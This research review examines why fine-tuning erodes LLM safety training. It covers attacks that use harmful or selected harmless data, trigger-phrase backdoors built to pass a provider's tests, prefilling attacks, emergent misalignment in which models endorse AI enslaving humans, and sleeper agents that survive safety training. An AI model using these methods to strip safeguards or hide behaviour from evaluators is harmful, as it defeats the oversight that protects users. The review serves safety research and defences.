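OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in their experiments. OpenAI's general-purpose moderation tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers, and two others flagged between 4% and 27%. Better screening seems to have been possible, because the researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest score for harm. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the company may have improved its screening since.

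By 2026, an off-the-shelf tool could reliably recognise openly harmful data. Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, flagged every example in Wang and colleagues' openly harmful training set, but only 5% of the examples in their identity-changing one. Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge had also missed all of their identity-changing data. Filters for harmful content are poorly suited to such data because it contains little harmful content to detect.

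*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially prepared harmless data cut safety scores by over 60% on average in open-weight models and also made three closed commercial models less safe.

Testing the tuned model before serving it would catch most of the damage described so far, but a customer can train a model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that behaved badly mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate on their usual test was 63.3% with the phrase and 4.2% without it, not far above the original model's 1.8%, so a provider who didn't know the phrase would have had little reason for concern.

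Another option is to mix refusals into every customer's fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Harmless data varies widely

Two harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects on safety. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Some sets were random, and others contained the examples most similar to harmful training data, as measured by either the model's internal representations or its gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of 520 harmful requests for which a GPT-3.5 judge gave the model's answer the worst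 score. The figures for sets of 100 are averages over five training runs.

| Training data | ASR with Alpaca | ASR with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples with similar representations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples with similar gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the original model's attack success rate from 0% to 65.8%, slightly less than the most damaging selection of harmless examples did. The difference is small, and judging by phrase matching reverses the order, with 94.6% for the harmless selection and 95.3% for the harmful data. Selections from Dolly did less damage than the harmful examples. A safer conclusion is that the most damaging harmless examples can do about as much damage as harmful ones.

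The choice of examples can also reduce the damage. When He and colleagues trained the model on the Alpaca examples at the bottom of their gradient ranking, the ASR was 3.8%, lower than with a random selection. The ASR therefore ranged from 3.8% to 71.0% across equally sized sets of harmless examples from the same source.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, repeated the comparison on the same model, using 100 Alpaca examples at a time and the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' test. Training on random examples made no real difference to the average harmfulness score, which was 1.18 before and 1.13 after. The score rose to 3.52 with harmless examples chosen by He and colleagues' method and to 3.55 with openly harmful ones.

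All of this training made the model a worse assistant. Its general ability score fell from 5.40 to 3.61 after the random examples, to 3.62 after the harmful ones and to 4.06 after the selected ones. An honest customer would probably notice the drop and discard the model. An attacker would have a less capable model, which makes the high harmfulness scores somewhat less alarming.

Estimates of the damage from ordinary benign fine-tuning also differ. Three teams trained Llama 2 7B Chat on all of Alpaca and reported average harmfulness scores of 1.79 (Qi and colleagues), 2.5 (He and colleagues) and 1.38 (Guan and colleagues). They didn't all use the same test requests or judge, which may account for much of the spread. Qi and colleagues also found that more aggressive training settings than Meta recommends generally led to more harm, so a customer who chooses settings carelessly can do more damage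 with the same data.

In Wang and colleagues' study, most kinds of harmless fine-tuning data weakened safety training much less in the newer models than in the older ones. The table shows average harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for one of the study's three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples from Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
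| Alpaca examples selected as in He and colleagues | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Identity-changing examples | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Harmless requests that the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Ordinary benign data barely affected these models, and the two kinds of data that had been very damaging to Llama 2 had only small effects. Better safety training may partly explain this. But the studies also trained and tested the models differently, and Qi and colleagues had worded their test requests to match their identity-changing data. Showing that models have become more robust would require testing old and new models under identical conditions.

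A model that keeps its safety training when fine-tuned on an ordinary customer's data may still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses harmless data. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, using a procedure that other researchers had designed to break refusals. Llama's refusal rate on 50 harmful requests fell from 74% to 6%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 22%. This was not benign fine-tuning, even though the data was harmless, because the aim was to weaken safety.

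Li and colleagues also point out that the model with the stronger initial refusals kept more of them. Qwen retained 22% of its original refusal rate and Llama about 8%. The pattern may be real, but it rests on two models from different families, which differ in much more than their initial refusals. Qwen still refused 11 of 50 requests, but its refusal rate fell by more percentage points than Llama's. The survey identified refusals by matching phrases, so some of the apparent compliance may have been useless to an attacker. Base models put through the same procedure refused between 0% and 6% of the requests, so Llama ended up refusing no more often than models that had never had safety training.

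### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

He and colleagues' gradient measure suggests one cause. When a model trains on an example, it adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model considers the example's answer unlikely. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. After one small update on a harmless example, the loss on a harmful example falls by approximately:

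η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the size of the update, g₁ is the gradient for the harmless example and g₂ is the gradient for the harmful one. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and an update that makes the harmless answer more likely also makes the harmful answer more likely, even though the two texts are about different subjects.

This can't be the whole explanation. When He and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful data, the ranking failed. The 100 most similar examples led to an ASR of 4.9%, and the 100 least similar led to 47.9%. The ranking worked only once they also considered how much each example differed from safe answers to harmful requests. They suspect that similarity to harmful data alone misses other influences. An example's effect seems to depend on whether it pushes the model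 away from refusing, as well as towards harmful answers.

The format of the answers may also matter. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics, and random mathematical data weakened safety training more than random selections from more varied datasets. Answers in these formats tend to start on the task at once. Since refusals seem to depend largely on the first few tokens of an answer, training a model to start immediately could weaken them. A company building a mathematics tutor would naturally use data of this kind, so it could weaken its model's safety training without intending to.

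Wang and colleagues propose that both harmful and harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training by teaching a model to answer requests it would previously have refused. Harmless requests can have this effect if the model initially refuses them, for instance because their wording sounds dangerous. The researchers trained models to give harmless answers to such requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on these requests fell from 34.2% to 1.9%. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, which is why that row of the table stands out from the other harmless data. Llama Guard flagged none of the training examples.

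The change didn't always carry over to harmful requests. Wang and colleagues compared two datasets that used the same harmless answers and contained requests the model initially refused at similar rates (91% and 94%). The model complied with 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second. They attribute the difference to a superficial cue in the second dataset, which let the model treat the training requests as a special case and keep its general tendency to refuse. They ran each version only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

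If this is right, a developer who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing harmless requests, as many users would like, may also make it less safe. The risk could be modest with realistic data, since other harmless datasets that Wang and colleagues built on the same idea had smaller effects.

These explanations all concern the data used to undo safety. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instead study the refusals the model originally learned. They gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Half of its answers to the harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening for the harmless ones appeared in about 1% of answers.

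Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request and, for comparison, one fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated them for harmful requests it had never seen. When the refusals were written for each particular request, the model did not converge on a single answer. They infer that a stock refusal is something like a habit, with little connection to what the model understands about the request. Such a habit is quick to learn and easy for later training to overwrite.

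More varied refusals lasted longer in their experiments, but not long enough to solve the problem. They trained Mistral 7B, a base model, on such refusals themselves, and its share of moderately or very harmful answers rose from 10.5% after this safety training to 70.1% after further training on harmless data. So the wording of refusals can explain only part of the fragility.

### When fine-tuning changes a model's disposition

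Fine-tuning can also damage alignment while leaving refusals largely intact. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers were code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending violence to someone with marital problems.

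The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They measured it by asking eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having another model judge the answers, excluding incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 0% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate after the same kind of training was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. More capable models may therefore be more vulnerable to it. But the researchers chose the questions to bring out the behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often a model would misbehave in normal use.

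Betley and colleagues conclude that the change depends on the apparent intent behind the training answers, not on the flawed code alone. Similar misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, or when the training code was secure. Giving a user flawed code without saying so is something a malicious assistant would do, and the model seems to generalise from that to being malicious in other ways.

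The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. Counting refusals would therefore have missed most of the damage from training on insecure code.

Even a test of dispositions can miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when a question was formatted like the training data. Asking for the answer as Python code raised the rate for every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had appeared unaffected on the original questions. They also trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

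Several other kinds of narrow data have similar effects. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. They also produced misalignment themselves by training on number sequences generated by a model they had told to be evil. Many of the numbers, such as 666, had unpleasant associations, and a filter could in principle remove them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence that contained one of 34 suspicious numbers. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. A provider would probably not catch such data by reading it.

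In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, so a few bad examples in a large dataset may do little. The same study found that further training on a few good examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different field. A bad disposition acquired through fine-tuning may therefore be about as easy to remove as a good one.

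Stopping the training early doesn't look like a reliable remedy. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, as it was trained on either secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, the two versions began to differ in their preference for misaligned answers, and that preference kept rising steadily in the version trained on insecure code. The model was still improving at the coding task during this period, so at no point had it mastered the task without also becoming more misaligned.

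They also trained the base version of this model, and it developed emergent misalignment too, so the effect is not a side effect of post-training. When the researchers asked both versions the same questions inside a programming task, the base model gave misaligned answers more often. They advise caution about the exact rates, because a misaligned answer written as code is hard to tell apart from the insecure code the model had learned to write. But other researchers found a similar difference in OpenAI's o3-mini, where a version without safety training became more misaligned than one with it. Safety training may therefore give a model some protection against emergent misalignment, though it does not prevent it.

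## Why is safety added by fine-tuning so easily undone?

One explanation, token depth, is that safety fine-tuning mostly changes how a model begins its answers, so an attacker only has to change the beginning back. Another, elasticity, is that pretraining uses so much more data than fine-tuning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. Experiments support both, but neither explains all the results, and some behaviours that fine-tuning adds are hard to remove.

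### A few decisive tokens

Safety-trained models refuse in very repetitive language. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's open-weight Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

The researchers tested how much these openings matter by beginning base models' answers with the first words of a refusal and letting the models continue. The table shows how often the resulting answers were harmful.

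| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions of these models gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without any added words, so adding four or five words made the base models nearly as safe. In ordinary text, people who decline to do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety fine-tuning could therefore take a shortcut and only train the model to start refusing, because the base model can already continue a refusal.

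Qi and colleagues looked for this shortcut by comparing the safety-trained model with its base model one token at a time. At position *k* of an answer, each model gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

Dₖ = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y before k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y before k)) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v) × log(π_aligned(v) / π_base(v))

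Here x is the request, "y before k" is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If the aligned model gives one of them a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, it is about 0.005.

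For both Llama and Gemma, across 330 harmful requests each paired with a harmful answer, the divergence Dₖ was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as its base model would.

A test on direct requests can't reveal this. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product of two factors:

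π(h | x) = π(first k tokens of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first k tokens of h)

Training can make a full harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first few tokens. Prefilling supplies those tokens, so the outcome depends on how likely the model is to continue from them. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with almost none of the direct requests, but its attack success rate was 42.1% after 5 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The rate after 40 tokens is not far below the base model's 68.6%, although the two figures come from different tests.

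Newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal rates for harmful requests typically fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a refusal that came later or in unusual words.

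Fine-tuning attacks change a model most at the first few tokens of its answers. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss at each token position. The model assigned much lower probability to the first few tokens of the harmful answers than to the rest, so the loss and its gradients were largest there. The tuned model also differed most from the original at these positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

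A hypothetical example shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time. The odds of a refusal are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 6, to −1.4, the probability of a refusal falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. If the rest of each answer follows from its opening, the share of harmful answers rises from 1% to about 80%, although fine-tuning has changed only the opening. If the model also abandoned nine in ten harmful answers after starting them, the share would be only about 8%.

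Qi and colleagues then tested whether the opening is the cause. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. After training on the harmful examples, Llama's ASR was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. An attacker who holds the weights would leave the penalty out, but the result is good evidence that this kind of attack works mainly through the opening.

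### Why training concentrates on the opening

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to abandon.

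*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the score of each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.90 for a token with a probability of 0.10, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. A base model can already continue a refusal, so it gives the later tokens a high probability and learns little from them.

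The proof assumes that, after some point in the answer, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's probabilities at these positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. This weakens the training signal from these later tokens in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

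Real models only roughly satisfy the theorem's assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured two base Llama models on 256 harmful requests and found that next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. They argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language, but 0.5 is still far from 1. A token at 0.5 still receives a substantial training signal, so the theorem explains why training favours the opening tokens but not why the model would learn almost nothing from later ones.

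Other researchers attribute the imbalance to different parts of the training process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to how language models are trained in general, because early tokens influence many more predictions than late ones do. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, attributes it to the data, in which the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens. These causes could all operate at once.

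*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes beyond them. In a standard refusal, those positions are the first few tokens, but they might come later in a model trained to answer differently. Lyu and colleagues also show that a model can be diverted into a harmful answer even after a long refusal, so protecting only the opening would not be enough.

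### Refusal inside the network

Refusal also seems to occupy a small part of the network. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Arditi and others that traces safety behaviour to very few directions in a model's internal activations, and to a few layers and neurons. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Boyi Wei and colleagues separated the neurons critical for safety from those that matter for general usefulness.

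Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disconnects it from the output. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, which raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy fell by only about 10% in a comparison model they had trained on science questions.

They then read the model's internal state after each layer, just before it wrote its first token, by converting that state into scores for possible next tokens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated a margin:

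mₗ = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

In the original model, the margin became positive near the output, so the model refused. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The fine-tuning had not removed the model's tendency to refuse, but the tendency to comply was now stronger.

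This would explain why refusal is easy to restore. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples brought it back, and that supplying a fixed refusal opening halved the attack success rate without any training. The second result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because supplying an opening also works on base models that never had safety training. They also swapped internal states between the two models and found that the last layer had the greatest effect on refusal. But the state after that layer directly determines the next token, so we would expect swapping it to change the outcome.

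Guo and colleagues' results also conflict with the earlier finding that some harmless examples damage safety far more than others. In their experiments, random examples broke safety about as much as examples from either end of a gradient ranking. They appear to have done at least some of the safety training themselves, and it may have been weak enough for almost any further training to break it.

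Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs that a model internally represents the harmfulness of an answer while producing it. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, though it may partly have detected the subject of the text, which a base model would also represent. But inserting the marker also made Claude Sonnet 4 go back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. This fits the token-depth explanation well, since safety training has taught the model to refuse at the start of its turn and the marker makes the middle of an answer look like a new start.

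### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues attribute the fragility of safety training to the amount of data it uses. They treat a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a dataset better can therefore compress it more.

Their theorem concerns a model trained on three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalised compression rates for the first two datasets, where the researchers treat a lower rate as better. Let k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|. When k is very large and l is very small:

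dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), and both derivatives are positive.

The symbol Θ means the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. As the later fine-tuning grows, the model gets worse at compressing both earlier datasets, but roughly k times as fast for the alignment data. A model with limited capacity does best overall by preserving the patterns that make up most of its data, and alignment data is a very small share of the total. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

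Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 500 billion tokens and fine-tunes it for safety on 4 billion, so k is 125. Ignoring the constant factor, later training would cause 125 times as much disruption to what the model learned from safety fine-tuning as to what it learned in pretraining.

That constant may not be safe to ignore. The theorem assumes that the probabilities within each dataset follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same exponent, α. In the proof, the factor is k/α² for very large k. Ji and colleagues assume that α is large but don't give it a value. If α were 10, the factor would be far smaller than 125. They say the choice of distribution is the theory's main limitation. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, that text consists of only two kinds of token, and that a larger model captures longer stretches of text perfectly.

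More seriously, the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Real training happens in sequence, so the most recent data has far more influence. Ten harmful examples mixed into billions of tokens would hardly matter, yet ten examples at the end of training removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The theorem may help explain why alignment is lost before general knowledge, but not why so little data is enough to remove it.

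In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved a copy of each at three stages. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the gaps in loss ranged from only 0.0002 to about 0.1, and the earlier versions' answers might simply have been easier to predict.

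A second experiment measured how quickly models revert. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative film reviews or unsafe conversations. Models given more of the initial training started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was always steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models returning close to their pretrained behaviour.

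Surprisingly, more safety training led to a faster loss of safety. The theorem compares two datasets within one model, so it does not directly predict this. If anything, the spring analogy suggests the opposite, since a larger fine-tuning dataset should act as a stiffer spring. Ji and colleagues argue that a model with more safety training has moved further from its pretrained behaviour, and so has further to return.

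The effect grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and also appeared in one with 72 billion. It also grew with the amount of pretraining across versions of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. If this holds generally, safety fine-tuning could become more fragile as models grow. But larger and better-trained models may also learn faster from any new data, including the data that undoes their safety training. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

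Elasticity is not specific to safety. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order of training, using negative film reviews first and then positive ones, the models reverted in the same way. A harmful tendency added by fine-tuning should therefore be as easy to undo as a safe one.

### Is fine-tuning shallow by nature?

Some harmful behaviours have proved much harder to undo than safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoors survived subsequent safety training, which shows that further fine-tuning does not always easily remove what earlier fine-tuning added.

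The likely reason is that later training mostly changes how a model behaves in the situations it covers. Developers who don't know what triggers a hidden behaviour can't include the trigger in their safety training, so that training may leave the behaviour largely untouched. Ordinary refusals may be fragile partly because any harmful request will elicit them, so an attacker who wants to remove them knows which situations to train on.

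A backdoor, like a refusal, can depend on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack success rate was 90.9% with the trigger and 7.6% without it. When they repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate with the trigger was only 10.9%, which suggests that the backdoor works mainly through those tokens. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. If it did, a behaviour that depends mainly on the first few tokens could still be durable.

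Fine-tuning can affect more than the opening tokens of a response, depending on how developers do it. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens by 3.3 on average at positions 20 to 100. Teaching the model in stages, from easy examples to hard ones, lowered it by 9.0 and made prefilling less effective.

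Training can also move the decisive position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. The difference between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. This is what we would expect from Young's proof. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, which suggests that safety still depends on the decision after it has been moved.

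### Telling the explanations apart

The token-depth and elasticity explanations predict different results in several experiments. If token depth is the main cause, protecting the opening tokens of a response should protect the model, and it did in Qi and colleagues' test. Elasticity doesn't explain why the first five tokens would matter more than any others.

However, token depth does not explain why reversion would get faster with more pretraining. It also fits the film reviews poorly, because a review's mood does not depend on a stock opening the way a refusal does. If models revert in both tasks, the cause is probably more general than the loss of an opening.

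The token-depth explanation also predicts that a model trained to refuse further into an answer should withstand fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues trained such a model. It resisted prefilling very well and lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety. Depth seems to help more against prefilling than against fine-tuning, because fine-tuning data can push against refusal at every position in the answer.

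Ji and colleagues trained safe models on unsafe examples, so the models could have become unsafe by learning from the new data rather than by returning to their pretrained behaviour. Training on data unrelated to safety would be a better test of elasticity. If elasticity is right, the model would still drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, whereas simple overwriting would leave its safety intact unless the new data happened to affect its refusals. The damage from benign fine-tuning fits elasticity, but it varies widely between harmless datasets, which suggests that the content of the data matters as well as its amount.

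The speed of the damage could provide another test of these explanations. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) divides them into those based on the geometry of gradients and those based on shifts in a model's outputs. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which belongs to the first group, argues that harmless fine-tuning may initially avoid the weights that matter for safety, but that the curvature of the loss then steers it towards them. Under certain conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16.

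Damage of this kind would start slowly and accelerate, while Ji and colleagues observed a steep initial decline that levelled off. The two patterns may be compatible, because Ji and colleagues used data that directly opposed the earlier training. Researchers could test which pattern occurs in harmless fine-tuning by measuring safety after every few updates. A fourth-power law could describe only the early part of such a curve, since the share of harmful answers can't exceed 100%.

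The explanations also imply different things about whether pretraining would make safety last. If durability depends on the amount of data, safe behaviour that makes up a large part of the pretraining corpus should survive fine-tuning far better than behaviour added at the end. If it depends on how many tokens into a response the safety training reaches, pretraining would help only if it changed how the model continues once a harmful answer has begun. Merely adding more refusals to the corpus might still shape only the first few tokens, leaving safety just as fragile.

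## Can safety fine-tuning be made to resist later attack?

Better fine-tuning can make refusals much more robust to jailbreaks and prefilling, so part of their fragility comes from how developers usually train them. A provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers can also prevent most of the damage from known attacks. But researchers have not yet shown that any fine-tuned refusal reliably withstands an attacker who has the model's weights.

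### Training a model to recover

If safety training fails because it only teaches a model to open with a refusal, an obvious remedy is to teach it to refuse later as well. Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They placed the first k tokens of h in the model's answer and trained it to continue with r. The training minimises:

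α × E[−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y | x′)]

E is an average over the training examples. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful beginning. The second term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour by training the model on harmless requests x′ and the original model's answers y. The researchers set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 in half of the cases, so that the model was also trained on ordinary refusals, and picked k at random between 1 and 100 in the rest.

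Meta has not released its alignment process for Llama 2 7B Chat, so Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

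The model remained about as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection was strongest against prefilling, which the training directly imitates, and weakest against optimised text.

Zhang and colleagues later used much longer harmful beginnings to test a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this kind of training. After a 500-token beginning, this version refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The training therefore helped well beyond 100 tokens, but its effect weakened with length. It made almost no difference to one automated jailbreak, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it.

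Further fine-tuning easily removed the added depth. When the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the deepened Gemma model refused to continue about 90% of the time, but only 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Qi and colleagues had found that, after fine-tuning on harmless data, their deepened Llama model kept more of its safety than the original did. Both findings could be right, because a model may lose its ability to recover mid-answer while still refusing most direct requests. Like other safety fine-tuning, recovery training is a small amount of training added at the end, and later training seems to overwrite it in much the same way.

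### Changing the order of the safety data

Kumar and colleagues got deeper refusals from ordinary preference data by changing the order in which the model saw it. Each example pairs a safe answer y⁺ with an unsafe one, y⁻. Before training, the researchers had the model write its own answer ŷ and calculated:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

The function cos measures how similar two texts are, using vectors that represent their meaning. An example with a high m is easy, because the model's answer is already similar to the safe example. The researchers sorted the examples into three groups from easy to hard and trained on one group at a time, gradually adding the harder examples within each. DPO, the form of preference training they used, normally penalises a model for moving away from a fixed copy of its starting point. They replaced that copy at each stage with the model from the previous stage,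 so the model could move further from the original.

They started with versions of three open-weight models whose safety training others had removed. The table shows how often prefilling succeeded.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| DPO in stages | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded an average of 37.4% of the time with ordinary DPO and 20.9% with the staged version. General ability changed by about three points at most, and the models almost never refused harmless requests.

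At token positions 20 to 100, the staged training lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens by an average of 9.0, making them about 8,000 times less likely, compared with a drop of 3.3, or about 27 times less likely, for ordinary DPO. Prefilling still worked 15% to 29% of the time. The researchers measured the drop on unsafe answers from their own preference data, and a model that avoids those answers can still give other unsafe ones.

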